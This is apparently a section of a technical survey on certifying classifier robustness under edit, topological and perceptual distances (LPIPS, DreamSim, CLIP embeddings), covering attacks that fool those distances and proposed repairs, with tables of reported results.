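The same approach works for inputs other than images. The Levenshtein distance between two texts is the smallest number of character insertions, deletions and replacements that turns one into the other. *Principles of Lipschitz continuity in neural networks* (2026) notes that this distance is a metric. However, it applies only to characters, and a network's inner layers produce sequences of real-valued vectors.

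Abad Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher (2025), in *Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance*, solved this with the ERP distance, which extends edit distance to sequences of vectors. Inserting or deleting a vector adds its length to the ERP distance, and replacing one vector with another adds the distance between them. Inserting "r" to turn "cat" into "cart" therefore adds the length of the vector for "r".

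They could then bound each layer in turn. The layer that assigns a vector to each character has a constant equal to the largest change a single edit can make to its output. A convolution of width q spreads an edit over q positions, so its constant is the sum of the norms of its q weight matrices. The network then adds up the vectors at all positions, so it doesn't matter that an insertion shifts the later characters. The product of all the layers' constants bounds how much one edit can change the lead of one class over another. If that product is 1 and the lead is 2.7, two edits cannot change the prediction.

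The LipsLev method divides each layer's output by the layer's constant during training. On AG-News, a collection of news items sorted by topic, the most accurate classifier got 74.80% right. Its certified accuracy was 38.80% at one edit and 13.93% at two. Checking every possible single edit, up to 85,686 per text, showed a true robust accuracy of 62.07% at one edit, so the certificate missed more than a third of the robust cases. Computing the certificate took about 0.01 seconds per text, compared with 29 seconds for the exhaustive check. On 50 much longer fake-news articles, one version had 98.00% accuracy, and its certified accuracy was 91.33% at one edit and 75.33% at two.

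Abad Rocamora and colleagues also tried penalizing the Lipschitz bound instead of enforcing it. Unlike a gradient penalty, this still allows valid certificates, because the certifier can compute the bound from the trained weights. The results below are for SST-2, a set of sentences labelled by sentiment, where a classifier that always gives the same answer scores 55.7%.

| Training | Accuracy | Certified accuracy | Bound on the Lipschitz constant |
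| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No penalty | 87.2% | 0.0% | 129.1 |
| Penalty weight 0.001 | 86.2% | 0.0% | 37.7 |
| Penalty weight 0.01 | 81.6% | 0.1% | 8.8 |
| Penalty weight 0.1 | 57.5% | 34.1% | 0.1 |
| Constant held to 1 | 66.6% | 7.2% | 1.0 |

The strongest penalty gives the highest certified accuracy, but only because the classifier's output hardly changes with its input. Holding the Lipschitz constant to 1 gives a more useful model, though it lowers accuracy by about 20 points and certifies few sentences.

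These classifiers had a single convolutional layer. Extending the method to transformers would require a bound for attention and another for the tokenizer, which merges characters into larger units before the network processes them. Edit distance also does not always match human judgement, since one edit turns "now" into "not".

### Distances between topological summaries

Agerberg, Guidolin and colleagues (2025), in *Certifying Robustness via Topological Representations*, certified classifiers of point clouds, describing each cloud by its loops. As a ball grows around every point, loops form between the balls at one radius and fill in at a larger one. A persistence diagram records these two radii for each loop. The bottleneck distance pairs the loops in one diagram with those in another and takes the largest change in the best pairing. A loop can be left unpaired, which counts as only a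 small change if the loop is short-lived. If one diagram has a loop from 1 to 3 and the other has a loop from 1 to 3.2 and a short-lived one from 0.5 to 0.52, the distance is 0.2.

The network first turns the diagram into a list of numbers using a method called the stable rank, which has a known Lipschitz constant K from the bottleneck distance to L∞. It passes these numbers through units that compute ‖x − w‖∞ + b, each of which is 1-Lipschitz in L∞. Each score is therefore K-Lipschitz in the bottleneck distance, so the certified radius is M / (2K).

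Agerberg and colleagues compared their network with Perslay on ORBIT5K, where the task is to identify which of five settings of a dynamical system produced a point cloud. Perslay learns from the same diagrams, but without a controlled Lipschitz constant.

| Network | Accuracy | Distance 0.01 | Distance 0.1 | Distance 1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stable Rank Network, certified | 79.6% | 78.8% | 74.6% | 51.3% |
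| Perslay, under attack | 84.4% | 27.4% | 24.8% | 24.8% |

The certified figures are lower bounds on robust accuracy and the figures under attack are upper bounds, so the true gap is at least as large as the gap in the table. The constraint lowered accuracy on unaltered inputs by about five points.

Training also adjusts how the stable rank scales the radii, but this cannot cause the collapse that can occur when φ is trained jointly. The bottleneck distance compares the diagrams before any trained layer processes them, so training can change K but not the distance. Levenshtein distance is fixed in the same way. Both cases were tractable because the distance was explicitly defined and every later layer could be bounded in terms of it.

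A frozen perceptual embedding also provides a fixed distance, and bounding the head is even easier because d_φ is L2 on the embeddings. But persistent homology has the further advantage of stability theorems, which limit how far the diagram can move when the original points move slightly. LPIPS and DreamSim have no comparable theorem with a useful constant for the step from pixels to embedding.

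## Classifiers trained and certified under LPIPS

Laidlaw and colleagues trained classifiers to resist attacks bounded by LPIPS but did not certify them. Voráček and Hein later certified a simpler classifier against every change within an LPIPS radius, to their knowledge the first such certificate. Both papers use the unweighted, square-rooted form of LPIPS, which is an embedding distance, so the results of the previous section apply.

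### The neural perceptual threat model

Ideally, a threat model would contain every change that people cannot see. Laidlaw and colleagues define this set as all images x′ with d\*(x, x′) ≤ ε\*, where x is the original image, d\* is the true perceptual distance, and the threshold ε\* may differ from image to image. Nobody can compute d\*, so they replace it with LPIPS and use one fixed threshold ε. They call the resulting LPIPS ball around x the neural perceptual threat model. They deliberately exclude visible changes that preserve the meaning, such as a sticker on a stop sign.

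An attack on a classifier f searches this ball for an image that f scores higher for an incorrect class than for the correct one. This is fairly easy in an L2 ball, because the best small step follows the gradient and an image that leaves the ball can be brought back by scaling down the change. In an LPIPS ball, finding the best step and bringing the image back both involve a neural network.

Perceptual Projected Gradient Descent (PPGD) treats φ as linear near the current image. If J is the matrix of φ's derivatives and g is the gradient of the attacker's objective, the best step of a given LPIPS length is proportional to (JᵀJ)⁻¹g. This step favours changes that φ is less sensitive to. For example, if φ multiplies brightness by 2 and colour by 0.5, and the objective rises equally fast in both, the step is proportional to (1/4, 4), so the attack changes colour 16 times as much as brightness.

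The Lagrangian Perceptual Attack (LPA) replaces the hard limit with a penalty and maximizes

(rival's score − correct score) − λ · max(0, d(x, x′) − ε).

The penalty is zero inside the ball. With ε = 0.5, the penalty for an image at distance 0.6 is 0.001 if λ = 0.01 and 10 if λ = 100. The attack runs five rounds, starting at λ = 0.01. In each round it follows the gradient with shrinking steps, and if the image ends outside the ball, it multiplies λ by ten. If the image is still outside after the last round, a version of Newton's method moves it back in.

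### Perceptual adversarial training

Perceptual adversarial training runs such an attack on each training image and trains the classifier on the result. To save time, the attack uses a single round, with λ rising from 1 to 10, and skips the final correction. Some attacked images therefore lie outside the ball, which does no harm in training but would make the attack invalid as a test.

The externally bounded version computes φ with a separate fixed network, AlexNet. The self-bounded version uses the classifier's own layers, so the distance changes as the classifier learns. Training could then distort the distance to make the task easier, as it could with any φ trained together with the classifier. Laidlaw and colleagues avoid rewarding this distortion by evaluating every classifier with the AlexNet distance.

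The classifiers are ResNet-50s tested on ImageNet-100, which contains every tenth ImageNet class. The "all five" column counts an image only if the classifier withstands the L∞, L2, JPEG, bending (StAdv) and recolouring (ReColorAdv) attacks on it. All numbers are percentages.

| Training | Unaltered images | All five attacks | PPGD | LPA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| L∞ attacks | 81.7 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.0 |
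| L2 attacks | 75.3 | 12.3 | 22.0 | 0.5 |
| Perceptual, self-bounded | 72.6 | 32.5 | 29.2 | 2.4 |
| Perceptual, externally bounded | 75.7 | 25.5 | 31.1 | 1.6 |

Perceptual training used none of the five attacks, yet it more than doubled the best accuracy that other training methods achieved against all five together. A classifier trained on bending attacks withstood those attacks on 65.3% of images, compared with 51.3% for the self-bounded perceptual classifier, but it withstood all five on only 0.6%. Perceptual training does better overall because no single attack almost always succeeds against it.

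On CIFAR-10, the externally bounded version reached 27.8% accuracy against four attacks together. A classifier trained on those same attacks, using the worst of the four for each image, reached 21.4% and took about four times as long to train.

The results in the last column of the table are much less encouraging. LPA reduced the best classifier's accuracy to 2.4%, when guessing among 100 classes would give 1%. PPGD searched the same kind of ball around the same images but only reduced accuracy to 29.2%. If Laidlaw and colleagues had used only PPGD, their classifier's accuracy under attack would have appeared about twelve times as high.

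### Two radii from the same prototypes

Voráček and Hein keep the AlexNet embedding fixed and use a nearest-prototype classifier as the head. Its prototypes are labelled points in the embedding space.

The triangle inequality gives a certified radius of (b − a) / 2, where a is the image's distance to the nearest prototype of its own class and b is its distance to the nearest rival prototype. If these prototypes are at (0, 0) and (4, 0) and the image is at (1, 2), then a = √5 ≈ 2.236 and b = √13 ≈ 3.606, so the radius is about 0.685.

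That radius accounts for a move directly away from one prototype and directly towards the other. No such move exists from (1, 2). The label changes only on the vertical line through (2, 0), where the two distances are equal, and the image is exactly 1 away from that line.

In higher dimensions the line becomes a hyperplane halfway between the prototypes. Let D be the distance between them. If the image lies s along the line from its own prototype to the rival and h to the side, then a² = s² + h² and b² = (D − s)² + h². Subtracting gives b² − a² = D² − 2Ds, and therefore

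distance to the hyperplane = D/2 − s = (b² − a²) / (2D).

For the example, this is (13 − 5) / 8 = 1. The formula equals (b − a)/2 multiplied by (a + b)/D. Since a + b is at least D, the hyperplane radius is at least as large as the triangle-inequality radius. The two radii are equal for a correctly classified image only if it lies on the segment between the prototypes.

In practice, classifiers have many prototypes per class. An image keeps its label as long as, for every rival prototype, at least one own-class prototype is closer. For each rival, the certifier can therefore compute the distance to the hyperplane between that rival and whichever own-class prototype makes this distance largest. The certified radius is the smallest of these distances over all rivals. Always using the own-class prototype nearest to the image is faster and still gives a valid radius.

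On MNIST with L2 distances between pixels, Voráček and Hein's classifier had an average certified radius of 0.39 using the triangle inequality and 1.86 using the hyperplanes. The exact average distance to a change of label was 1.99. For an older prototype classifier by Saralajew and colleagues, exact computation raised the certified accuracy at a radius of 1.58 from the published 34.4% to 67.1%, without any change to the classifier.

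### Using the shape of LPIPS embeddings

The hyperplane radius is calculated as if an attacker could move the embedding anywhere, but LPIPS embeddings are more restricted. LPIPS scales the activations at each position in each layer to a fixed length, so each position's part of the embedding lies on a sphere. AlexNet's activations are also never negative, which limits them to the part of the sphere where every coordinate is zero or positive. The nearest point on the hyperplane is therefore usually not the embedding of any image.

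Suppose an embedding consists of a single position with two channels, so it lies on a quarter circle of radius 1. An image has the embedding (1, 0), its own prototype is (0.8, 0), and the rival prototype is (0.2, 0). The triangle inequality gives a radius of 0.3. The hyperplane between the prototypes is the vertical line x = 0.5, which gives a radius of 0.5. But the quarter circle meets that line only at (0.5, 0.866), which is a distance of 1 from the image's embedding.

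With thousands of positions the exact minimum is hard to compute, because spheres are not convex. A lower bound is enough for a certificate and has a short derivation. Let z be the image's embedding, w its own prototype and w′ the rival prototype. Let v = w′ − w, and redefine b, previously a distance, as (‖w‖² − ‖w′‖²) / 2. An embedding u is at least as close to w′ as to w exactly when ⟨u, v⟩ + b ≥ 0, where ⟨ , ⟩ is the inner product.

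Each of the N layers contributes 1 to the squared length of every embedding, so ‖u − z‖² = 2N − 2⟨u, z⟩. A limit on how large ⟨u, z⟩ can be is therefore a limit on how close u can come. For any number t ≥ 0,

⟨u, z⟩ ≤ ⟨u, z + tv⟩ + tb ≤ Σₚ rₚ‖(zₚ + tvₚ)⁺‖ + tb.

The first step adds t(⟨u, v⟩ + b), which is not negative on the rival's side. The second treats each position p separately. There uₚ has length rₚ and no negative entries, so negative entries of zₚ + tvₚ cannot help, and the symbol ⁺ replaces them with zero. The certified radius against this rival is

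√(2N − 2 · the smallest value of [Σₚ rₚ‖(zₚ + tvₚ)⁺‖ + tb] over t ≥ 0).

(The paper prints the formula with the sign of t reversed.) Every t gives a valid radius, so an imperfect search for the best t only makes the radius smaller. In the quarter-circle example, v = (−0.6, 0) and b = 0.3. Choosing t = 5/3 makes the sum zero and tb = 0.5, so the radius is √(2 − 1) = 1, which is exact.

The same argument gives an upper limit on LPIPS distance, against which radii can be compared. Inner products of non-negative vectors cannot be negative, so two images are at most √(2N) apart, where N is the number of layers. For AlexNet's five layers, this limit is √10 ≈ 3.16.

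### Certified accuracy on CIFAR-10

The perceptual prototype classifier correctly labels 80.3% of unaltered CIFAR-10 test images, compared with 49.2% for the same kind of classifier using L2 distance on pixels. The perceptual classifier's certified accuracy is 40.5% at an LPIPS radius of 0.5, the bound that Laidlaw and colleagues used for CIFAR-10. Voráček and Hein plot certified accuracy against radius with and without the sphere and sign constraints, which improve it greatly.

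Laidlaw and colleagues' externally bounded classifier had 71.6% accuracy on unaltered images and 9.8% under LPA at 0.5. The certified classifier is more accurate on unaltered images, and its guaranteed minimum accuracy is about four times the other classifier's accuracy under that particular attack.

The prototype classifier kept 70.3% accuracy under LPA, so its true robust accuracy at 0.5 lies between 40.5% and 70.3%. The gap may come partly from the certificate, which still covers embeddings that satisfy the constraints but that no image produces, and partly from the attack, which Laidlaw and colleagues designed for ordinary networks.

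The comparison favours the prototype classifier in one respect, because it classifies images by the same distance that limits the attacker, whereas a ResNet-50 starts from pixels and has to learn to ignore whatever AlexNet ignores. As with a jointly trained φ, training the embedding on the task's labels can also enlarge certified radii without bringing the distance closer to human judgement. Laidlaw and colleagues, for example, trained the AlexNet behind their CIFAR-10 distance on CIFAR-10.

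### Does robustness in LPIPS carry over?

Laidlaw and colleagues argued for LPIPS on the grounds that robustness to LPIPS attacks brings robustness to other attacks. Voráček and Hein tested their classifier against L2 and L∞ attacks and found that little robustness carried over. The table gives accuracy under attack in percent. The perceptually trained network is the externally bounded one, which Laidlaw and colleagues tested only at the largest L2 radius and the largest L∞ radius.

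| Attack and radius | Prototype classifier | Perceptually trained network |
| --- | --- | --- |
| L2, 0.14 | 51 | – |
| L2, 0.25 | 29 | – |
| L2, 0.5 | 5 | – |
| L2, 1 | 0 | 33.3 |
| L∞, 1/255 | 49 | – |
| L∞, 2/255 | 23 | – |
| L∞, 4/255 | 2 | – |
| L∞, 8/255 | 0 | 28.7 |

The classifier that is far more robust in LPIPS is far less robust in both pixel norms. Voráček and Hein conclude that it is an open question whether the LPIPS threat model leads to robustness against other threat models.

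The paper reports that 40.5% of test images are certified at an LPIPS radius of 0.5, but only 29% survive an L2 attack of size 0.25. If both figures describe the same images, at least 11.5% are certified but misclassified under the attack. The certificates are valid, so the attacked versions of these images must be more than 0.5 from the originals in LPIPS. An L2 change of 0.25, spread evenly over a CIFAR-10 image, moves each value by little more than one brightness level. For L∞ attacks that change each value by at most two levels, the same subtraction gives at least 17.5%.

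So the LPIPS ball of radius 0.5 leaves out some changes that are practically invisible, and a certificate inside it promises nothing about them. Near these images φ stretches some L2 changes by a factor of more than 0.5 / 0.25 = 2. That is a lower limit on the constant C that converts an LPIPS radius into an L2 radius, and the true value could be much higher. (LPIPS can itself be attacked, as a later section describes.)

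To explain why perceptual training carried over to other attacks, Laidlaw and colleagues point out that nearly all the ImageNet-100 images on which an L2 or bending attack succeeded were also vulnerable to LPA. This comparison covers only the original images. It shows that LPA finds some failure near each of them, but the altered image that the L2 attack produced may still be outside the LPIPS ball.

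The training itself more likely explains the broad robustness. Perceptual adversarial training adjusts every layer of the network using many kinds of altered images, some of them beyond the stated bound. The prototype classifier leaves AlexNet frozen, so it keeps all of AlexNet's sensitivity to small pixel changes. If this explanation is right, an LPIPS certificate on a frozen embedding cannot be expected to reproduce that robustness. These experiments do not separate the effect of training from that of architecture, because they differ in both.

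### Later tests against many attacks

Testing defences on attacks they were not trained for is older than perceptual training. In *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019) introduced four new attacks for this purpose and found that existing defences provided little robustness to attacks not used in training.

*MultiRobustBench* (Dai, Mahloujifar and colleagues, 2023), the largest later comparison, tested 16 defended CIFAR-10 models against nine types of attack at 20 strengths each. Its score divides a model's accuracy under an attack by that of a small network trained on that exact attack. A model with 20% accuracy scores 40 out of 100 if the small network has 50%.

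The best model scored 67.8 when averaged over attacks, and the top three by this measure had all been trained on pixel-norm attacks. Two models trained with the fast version of LPA ranked first and second by worst attack, with scores of 3.3 and 3.0. Dai and colleagues note that every model's worst-case score was below that of random guessing. This score depends only on the lowest of 180 results, so one very strong attack can give a low score to a model that is robust to moderate ones. The ranking still supports Laidlaw and colleagues' claim that LPIPS training leaves fewer gaps in robustness than the alternatives, but the remaining gaps are very large.

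Attacks that move pixels were generally the hardest to withstand. In further experiments, longer perceptual training raised the average score but lowered the worst-case score. The drop came from elastic attacks, which warp the image. Adding a million synthetic training images raised the average to 69.1 but barely changed the worst-case score.

*Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training* (2025) updates an already trained model when a new kind of attack becomes known, rather than trying to anticipate every attack. The method builds on adversarial training, so it provides no certificate either.

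### Later certificates

The literature still cites Voráček and Hein's figure of 40.5% for certified accuracy under LPIPS. Khan and colleagues report it in their November 2026 review of prototype classifiers, with no later result beside it.

Most work on perceptual distances has tried to make the distances themselves robust to attack, rather than to certify classifiers under them. *R-LPIPS* (2023) trains LPIPS on adversarial examples and suggests repeating perceptual adversarial training with the more robust distance, but it acknowledges that this distance has no theoretical guarantee. Ghazanfari and colleagues prove a guarantee for a network trained to imitate DreamSim. They certify that the network's choice of which of two images is closer to a reference stays the same within an L2 radius, but not that a classifier's label stays constant within a DreamSim radius. *Adversarially Robust CLIP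 Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics* (2025) also seeks distances that resist attack.

*Interpretable but Fragile?* (2026) certifies robustness in a different learned space by applying randomized smoothing to the latent code, the list of numbers from which an image generator produces a picture. Adding Gaussian noise to the code instead of the pixels gives a certified radius in L2 distance between codes. The ball of that radius can include changes of shape that would be very large in a pixel norm. However, it contains only pictures that the generator can make, so an attacker who edits pixels directly is outside the threat model. An LPIPS ball contains every image whose embedding is close enough, regardless of how the image was produced.

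## How perceptual distances are themselves fooled

A certificate in a perceptual distance is only as meaningful as the distance itself, which determines which images the certified ball contains. According to *E-LPIPS* (Kettunen, Härkönen and Lehtinen, 2019), such a distance should be small when people consider two images similar and large when they see a large difference. If the distance is large between images that look identical, an attacker can use an invisible change that falls outside the ball. If it is small between images that look different, both fall inside the ball and the certificate requires them to have the same label, as happens with pixel norms when the radius is too large.

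*Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality and Robust Similarity* (2026) measures errors in a perceptual distance by the gap between the intended distance and the computed one. It calls a computed distance robust if large gaps are hard to construct, but they are easy to construct for LPIPS and DreamSim.

### Images that look identical but lie far apart

Ghazanfari and colleagues attacked DreamSim on image triplets from NIGHTS. They changed only the reference image, searching for a small alteration that made DreamSim prefer the version people had rejected. The table shows percentage agreement with people for DreamSim and each of the three models it combines.

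| Embedding | Unaltered | L2 change of 0.5 | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CLIP | 93.91 | 29.93 | 8.44 | 1.20 |
| OpenCLIP | 95.45 | 72.31 | 42.32 | 11.84 |
| DINO | 94.52 | 81.91 | 59.04 | 19.29 |
| DreamSim | 96.16 | 46.27 | 16.66 | 0.93 |

An L2 change of 0.5, spread evenly over a 224-by-224 photograph, moves each pixel value by a third of a brightness level, and a change of 2.0 moves it by 1.3 levels. Combining CLIP, OpenCLIP and DINO helps slightly on unaltered images, but at 0.5 the combination is much easier to fool than OpenCLIP or DINO alone, presumably because the attacker can exploit CLIP.

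A 2AFC score can fall sharply even if the distances barely change, because two versions may be almost equally far from the reference. Ghazanfari and colleagues therefore also altered 500 ImageNet photographs, within an L2 limit of 1.0, to move their embeddings as far as possible from the originals. The mean DreamSim distance between a photograph and its altered copy reached about 0.6. That corresponds to an embedding distance of √1.2 ≈ 1.10, nearly four times the certified radius of 0.283 in the earlier examples.

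LPIPS has the same weakness. Kettunen and colleagues searched a small L2 ball around each of 30 photographs for the copy with the largest LPIPS distance. With VGG features, the copies were 3.12 times as far from their originals as different photographs in the set were from each other, yet they still looked very similar to the originals. In *R-LPIPS*, changing each pixel value by at most 13 brightness levels moved nearly every ImageNet-100 validation image to an LPIPS distance of more than 0.5 from its original. Laidlaw and colleagues had used a radius of 0.5 on CIFAR-10, but with an unweighted, square-rooted LPIPS, so the comparison is rough.

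Ghildyal and Liu (2023), in *Attacking Perceptual Similarity Metrics*, compared several distances on the 12,227 BAPPS triplets where all five people agreed which of two distorted images was closer to the reference. They altered the closer image until the distance preferred the other one. One attack, projected gradient descent (PGD), could change every pixel value by up to about four brightness levels. Another could change only one pixel and needed only the distance's output.

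| Distance | Agreement before attack | Correct choices flipped by PGD | Flipped by one pixel |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| L2 | 79.7% | 24% | 43% |
| SSIM | 80.8% | 54% | 18% |
| LPIPS (AlexNet) | 92.4% | 78% | 82% |
| LPIPS (VGG) | 89.8% | 88% | 66% |
| DISTS | 91.3% | 21% | 67% |

A metric's agreement with people on ordinary images doesn't predict its robustness to attack. DISTS and LPIPS match people about equally well before the attack, yet PGD flips 21% of DISTS's correct choices and 78% or more of LPIPS's. Ghildyal and Liu judged by eye that the changes were imperceptible and didn't run a separate user study. One altered pixel in a 64-by-64 patch may be visible, but it would rarely change which patch a person prefers.

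### Shifts of a single pixel

Some of these errors occur without an attacker. In *Shift-tolerant Perceptual Similarity Metric* (Ghildyal and Liu, 2022), 30 participants compared photographs of 256 by 256 pixels with shifted copies. They answered "same" for 93.3% of identical pairs, 80.7% of pairs with a one-pixel shift, and 56.0% of pairs with a two-pixel shift. Shifting both altered versions in a BAPPS triplet by one pixel changed which version had the smaller LPIPS distance to the reference in 6.8% of triplets when the images were about 64 pixels wide, and in 2.8% when they were about 256 pixels wide. The rates for L2 were 12.3% and 3.6%.

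These rates understate the problem for certification, which depends on a threshold rather than a ranking. *An Unsupervised Information-Theoretic Perceptual Quality Metric* (2020) found that shifts of up to five pixels lowered LPIPS's 2AFC score by less than one point. On the BAPPS same-or-different test, a two-pixel shift lowered its score by three to seven points, depending on the version.

The errors arise partly because networks skip pixels. The first layer of AlexNet applies its filters only at every fourth position. If a layer kept only every fourth pixel of the one-pixel checkerboard in both directions, all the pixels it kept would be the same colour, white for the original board and black for the shifted one. Blurring before skipping turns both boards the same grey. Ghildyal and Liu added such blurring to LPIPS and made the first layer skip fewer pixels. At the larger image size, one-pixel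 shifts then changed 0.57% of choices instead of 2.87%, while the 2AFC score fell only from 70.65% to 70.48%.

### Images that look different but lie close together

Kettunen and colleagues searched for images that look different but are very close in LPIPS. They took a photograph a and an unrelated photograph b, added slight noise to a, and measured the LPIPS distance between a and the noisy copy. Then they searched for the image closest to b in L2 that was no further from a in LPIPS than the noisy copy. If LPIPS were faithful to human perception, the result would still have looked like a. Instead, the results looked very different from a and were about 16 times as far from it in L2 as the noisy copy.

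Their analysis of small changes connects this failure with the previous one. Near a photograph, LPIPS without the square root is approximately vᵀHv / 2 for a small pixel change v, where H is its matrix of second derivatives. LPIPS increases fastest along the eigenvector of H with the largest eigenvalue and slowest along the one with the smallest. The ratio of these eigenvalues averaged about 112 million, so after taking the square root, two changes of equal L2 size can differ by a factor of about 10,000 in embedding distance. An attacker can use the sensitive directions to give invisible changes a large LPIPS distance, and the insensitive ones to give visible changes a small distance.

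An image that looks like noise can have nearly the same CLIP embedding as a photograph. *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics* started from a nearly uniform grey image and adjusted it to match a photograph's embedding. Across 100 photographs, the average cosine similarity reached 0.99, but the resulting images looked like noise. That similarity corresponds to an embedding distance of about 0.14, so a classifier with a certified radius of 0.283 around such a photograph would have to give the noise the same label.

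Other searches start from real photographs. *Intriguing Equivalence Structures of the Embedding Space of Vision Transformers* (2024) altered visibly different images until their embeddings nearly matched that of one chosen image. In *Intriguing Differences Between Zero-Shot and Systematic Evaluations of Vision-Language Transformer Models* (2024), photographs of a vase, a train and a clock, among others, ended up with similar embeddings in the model ImageBind, which classified them all as zebras.

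One altered image can show both kinds of error. *Are Vision Transformer Representations Semantically Meaningful?* (2025) altered medical images so that their embeddings matched those of images showing other conditions. The altered images still looked like their originals, but on one dataset their embeddings had an average cosine similarity of 0.84 to those of their targets and only 0.34 to those of their originals. For embeddings of length 1, these averages correspond to distances of about 0.57 and 1.15, which puts the altered images about twice as far from their originals as from images showing a different condition.

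*Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks* (Feather, Leclerc et al., 2023) studies the same mismatch using metamers, which are different inputs that produce the same response in a model.

Two different images can become identical even before they reach the network. If a program halves an image's width by averaging neighbouring pixels, the pairs (100, 100) and (140, 60) both become 100. Cakiroglu, Buxton and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Interface Aliases*, exploit this in real resizing software, which multiplies pixels by integer weights and adds them up. They search for integer patterns that the software maps exactly to zero, then use such a pattern to draw a visible mark that changes the correct answer to a question about the image. The marked and unmarked images reach the model as identical data. Their method could build such pairs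 for 17 of 20 resizing configurations and proved that its construction was impossible for the other three.

Any distance computed after resizing is exactly zero for such a pair, so retraining the network can't separate the two images. Adding the full-resolution pixels to the embedding, as described earlier, would separate them.

Most of these failures come from deliberate searches for images that fool the distance. *Generating metamers of human scene understanding* (2026) used generated images that had not been optimized this way, and found that a low DreamSim distance predicted that people would answer "same", while a low pixel error did not. DreamSim can therefore be useful for comparing ordinary images and still be unsafe as a limit on how much an attacker may change an image.

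### Averaging over random transformations

Kettunen and colleagues tried to repair LPIPS by averaging the distance over random transformations, each applied identically to both images. The transformations include shifts, flips, colour changes and downscaling. Their distance, E-LPIPS, also compares more layers, switches off random features and replaces max pooling with average pooling.

When Kettunen and colleagues repeated the search for an invisible change with a large distance, the average distance fell from 3.12 to 0.63 times the typical distance between photographs. In the search for visibly different images, the attack moved 3.0 times as far as the noisy copy, down from 16.2. The 2AFC score was 69.16%, between the scores of the VGG and SqueezeNet versions of LPIPS. The main drawback is the extra computation, since they recommend at least 300 evaluations for a precise distance, each about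 10% slower than LPIPS with VGG.

The repair is incomplete, because an attack built against a different distance can still fool E-LPIPS. Ghildyal and Liu slightly bent image patches and added small pixel changes to fool LPIPS with AlexNet, then tested the altered patches on other distances. In the strongest version of this test, the attack flipped 33% of E-LPIPS's correct choices and 13% of those made by the shift-tolerant LPIPS with AlexNet.

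### Adversarial training

*R-LPIPS* alters BAPPS patches so that the distance disagrees with human judgements, then trains the distance to resist those alterations. It trains only the channel weights and leaves AlexNet unchanged. On patches with artefacts from neural networks, an L∞ attack of 8/255 on one version reduced the 2AFC score of ordinary LPIPS from 83.5% to 70.0%, and that of R-LPIPS from 83.0% to 75.2%. The score on unattacked patches fell most for ordinary distortions such as blur, from 74.6% with LPIPS to 70.9% with R-LPIPS.

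Replacing LPIPS with R-LPIPS in the Lagrangian Perceptual Attack also reduced the accuracy of Laidlaw and colleagues' externally bounded CIFAR-10 classifier from 9.8% to 0.2% at a radius of 0.5. But R-LPIPS assigns smaller distances than LPIPS to small pixel changes, so the attack that uses it can make larger changes within the same radius.

Adversarially training the embedding itself works much better. *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics* compares two ways of doing this. FARE trains CLIP to keep its embedding of an attacked image close to the original CLIP's embedding of the clean image. TeCoA trains CLIP to match attacked images with their correct class names. Both use L∞ attacks of 4/255. The table shows percentage agreement with people before and after attacks on the reference image. The scores count agreement with one fixed answer per triplet,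 so those for BAPPS are not comparable with the earlier 2AFC scores.

| Distance | NIGHTS, unaltered | L∞ 4/255 | L2 3 | BAPPS, unaltered | L∞ 4/255 | L2 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DreamSim | 96.2 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 73.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| R-LPIPS | 71.6 | 16.2 | 26.9 | 72.8 | 7.0 | 12.3 |
| Original CLIP (ConvNeXt) | 87.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 68.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| CLIP with FARE | 90.6 | 74.3 | 66.1 | 74.0 | 19.0 | 6.0 |
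| CLIP with TeCoA | 92.3 | 81.9 | 78.5 | 74.1 | 26.8 | 15.8 |
| CLIP with TeCoA, then tuned on NIGHTS | 95.0 | 87.2 | 84.5 | 74.7 | 29.2 | 20.0 |

Robust training usually lowers accuracy on unaltered images, but here it improves agreement with people. The paper proposes that robust training suppresses features that invisible changes can alter, leaving features more closely related to the image's content. The gain in robustness is much smaller on BAPPS, where even the best distance metric scores below chance under attack.

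Robust training also reduces the problem of different-looking images with nearly equal embeddings. When the search from a grey image used a robust CLIP model, it recovered recognizable versions of the photographs. Results from different starting points differed mainly by small shifts or mirroring. *Counterfactual Explanations on Robust Perceptual Geodesics* (2026) likewise builds its perceptual distance from the features of a robust network.

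Both training methods lowered CLIP's accuracy at classifying unaltered images. In a test that detected explicit images by finding their nearest labelled neighbour, the FARE model detected 92.2% before an L∞ attack of 8/255 and 75.0% after it. DreamSim fell from 95.6% to 5.4% under the same attack. The TeCoA model detected only 79.0% even without an attack.

### What a certificate would still need

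Each of these repairs makes known attacks less successful, but none gives a proven limit on how far an embedding can move when pixels change. The measured robustness of R-LPIPS depends heavily on the test. In its original evaluation, its 2AFC scores stayed above 50% for every type of distortion at an L∞ radius of 8/255. In the later comparison in the table, it scored 7.0% on BAPPS at half that radius. The later test also used a different attack, enlarged the patches and altered the reference image, so the gap can't be attributed to a stronger search alone. Even so, the later result shows that the earlier scores aren't a lower limit on robustness in general.

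The evidence for the robust CLIP models is stronger. For one FARE model, increasing the L∞ search from 50 steps to 1,000 left the score at 74.3%, and a separate gradient-free attack found no further failures. But these results are upper bounds on true robustness, and larger changes reduced the scores of the models tested to zero.

E-LPIPS averages over random transformations such as shifts and colour changes, but this does not guarantee a Lipschitz bound either. Averaging over Gaussian noise does give one, because the noisy copies of two nearby images have heavily overlapping distributions, which forces their averages to be close. The shifted and recoloured copies of two slightly different images generally still differ slightly, and the network's output may still change greatly with each difference. Bounding E-LPIPS would therefore require bounding the network inside it.

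A 1-Lipschitz head on a frozen robust CLIP embedding would still have a valid certificate in that embedding distance, but there is no proven limit on how far an invisible change to the image can move the embedding. LipSim, by Ghazanfari and colleagues, has such a limit for small L2 changes. This kind of limit can't prevent different-looking images from having nearly equal embeddings, since even an embedding that maps every image to the same point would satisfy it.

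Perceptual hashes, short codes that let software recognize altered copies of an image, face both problems. *Double Down on Defense* (2026) introduces DualShield, a defence that requires no retraining, and tests its resistance to attacks and certified L2 robustness on eight hashing systems. It also checks whether the defence causes more collisions, in which different images match, because a hash could become more stable by matching too many images.

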